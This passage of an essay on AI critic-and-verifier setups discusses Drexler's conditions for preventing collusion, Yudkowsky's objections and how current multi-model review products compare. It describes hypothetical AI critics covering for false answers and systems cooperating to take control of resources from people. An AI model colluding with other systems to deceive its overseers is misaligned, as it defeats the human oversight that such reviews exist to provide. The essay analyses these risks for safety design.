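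The larger model's verifier also wasn't very good. On 43% of the lines the first answer was right and the verifier didn't object, and on another 13% the verifier objected to a right answer but the generator kept it. These account for 56 of the final 57 points, so revisions repaired almost nothing. On 30% of the lines the first answer was wrong and the verifier didn't object. It caught fewer than a third of the wrong first answers, and about half of its objections were to right ones. The gain is useful, but most of it seems to have come from better first answers rather than from a reliable critic.

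These rewards also depend on an answer key. Developers have one for practice tax returns but not for most questions they would like a critic's help with. They could train a verifier on questions with known answers and hope that it does well on others. An experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that training a critic can be difficult even with an answer key. Their critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth.

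### When a critic might not report what it finds

All these arrangements rely on the critic to expose the proposer. Two capable systems might instead collude, with the critic approving answers it has recognised as false. Drexler considers this possibility in section 20 of his 2019 report. He assumes that any individual system may have a reason to deceive people and asks how to get trustworthy answers from a group of such systems.

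He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and argues that engineers have practical reasons to choose the ones that make it harder. The 2019 list has five pairs of conditions. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 essay, adds a sixth, on communication.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Practical reason to choose the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | More proposals lead to better answers |
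| It works even if some refuse to join | One refusal can ruin it | Any of several critics may catch a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics do different jobs |
| Free communication | A few limited channels | Fewer parts of the system depend on each other |
| Repeated dealings in which each sees what the others do | Single decisions, mostly unseen | A fixed model without memory gives consistent results |
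| Every system has information about all of this | Systems lack this information | Each system gets only what its task requires |

The first three conditions work together. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of exposing a false answer that the others are covering up. With one critic, the cover-up has an 80% chance of surviving. Five independent critics reduce that to 33%, and twenty to about 1%. But if all twenty are copies that respond in the same way, the chance is still 80%. Adding critics also doesn't help if the others can outvote the one that objects.

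Systems that deal with each other repeatedly can exchange favours. Suppose a critic gains 5 points by exposing a proposer and 3 by covering for it in return for the same treatment. In a single decision, exposing the proposer earns more. Now suppose the two meet ten times, and that after an exposure they compete honestly and earn 1 point each at every later meeting. Exposing the proposer at the first meeting earns the critic 14 points in total, while ten rounds of favours earn it 30. A critic that has no memory and can't tell which system it is dealing with can't keep up such an exchange.

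Opposed rewards can remove one motive for collusion. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the debaters can't both gain by working together. The generator and verifier in the tax game can both earn full rewards, but scoring against the answer key penalises the verifier for covering up an error. Neither design guarantees how a model will behave after training, when it no longer receives rewards.

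### Would much smarter systems cooperate anyway?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, rejects Drexler's argument. If twenty systems much smarter than we are would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect that we could arrange for them to betray one another anyway. They may find a way to cooperate that we didn't foresee. They might not need to communicate, if each can predict how the others reason and cooperates with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join such an agreement, because we can't predict the systems' reasoning well enough.

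The systems wouldn't need the same goals to collude, either. Two systems might each want sole control of a resource that people now control. If they work against each other, people keep it. If they work together and then toss a coin for it, each has a 50% chance, so both prefer the coin toss even though their goals are incompatible. A system would have nothing to gain from this deal only if it would lose as much from its rival's victory as it would gain from its own. Yudkowsky doubts that current training methods let developers control models' goals precisely enough to make two systems' goals exact opposites.

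Drexler replies that this doesn't refute his proposal. He thinks that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, not just general remarks about smart entities. In the 2019 report he agrees with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, who had written that the case for robust collusion rests on many unstated assumptions. One is that a highly capable system must have goals for the wider world. A system may be extremely good at translating documents without having such goals.

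Drexler also considers the worst case, in which isolated systems work out that others like them exist and decide to cooperate. He argues that systems this clever would also work out that some others, including critics and competitors, are unlike them, and that collusion is risky.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well very capable systems could predict systems unlike themselves. If they could do this well, limits on communication would be a weak safeguard, and diversity would help less than Drexler expects. Diversity would be a strong defence if prediction works mainly between similar systems. Nobody has systems capable enough to settle this by experiment.

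Drexler is right that one workable arrangement would refute the claim that collusion is inevitable. But a company needs to know whether the particular systems it relies on will collude, and refuting that claim doesn't show that they won't. Drexler's statement that people can "readily" avoid collusion needs more support than an argument that some arrangement would prevent it.

A middle position seems more plausible than either extreme. It accepts that a large group of systems, carefully designed along Drexler's lines, could make collusion very unlikely, but holds that two systems in an unconstrained debate would become more likely to collude as they became more capable. A pair meets Drexler's first condition for easy collusion, and if both debaters are copies of one model, it meets the third as well. People who hold this view can also give AI systems jobs in which bad advice does limited harm.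 For example, a model could suggest where a route-planning program should search first, while the program proves which route is shortest, so a bad suggestion would waste time but couldn't change the answer.

### What today's products have in common with Drexler's design

Drexler's conditions also give a way to compare the arrangements that engineers use now.

| Arrangement | Systems | Models | What one dissenting system can do |
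|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code team's reviews | Several reviewers | All Claude | Block a merge, if its finding survives a vote |
| GitHub's critic | A main agent and a critic | Different families | Advise the main agent, which decides what to do |
| Microsoft's Council | Two writers and a judge | Writers from two companies | Put a conflicting report in front of the user |
| ProofCouncil | An author and its critics | The same model in both roles | Reject the proof |

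None of them meets all the conditions. Council probably comes closest to Drexler's design, because its writers work separately and neither can suppress the other's report, but it has only two writers.

When several copies of Claude miss the same bug, shared errors are a simpler explanation than collusion, and greater diversity would help with both problems. Similar systems can also mislead one another without any motive to deceive. Carro and colleagues had panels of three Claude judges discuss a debate until they agreed. When most of the panel had received true background beliefs, discussion lowered accuracy from 93% to 82%. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, which did not have to agree, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The three-judge and seven-judge panels differed in more than their models, but seven copies of Claude under the same rules as the mixed panels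 did slightly worse after discussion.

Drexler's claim that practical design leads to the safer conditions has therefore held up only in part. Engineers do add reviewers, but they have been slower to use different models, and they often have good reasons not to limit a system to a single decision without memory. For example, memory helps ProofCouncil's critic follow up its objections, but it also creates the kind of repeated dealings Drexler warns about. A fresh critic must also approve the proof.

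A builder who wanted to go further could run that last critic on another company's model, show it only the finished work and have it send its objections straight to a person. The main extra demand would be on that person's time.
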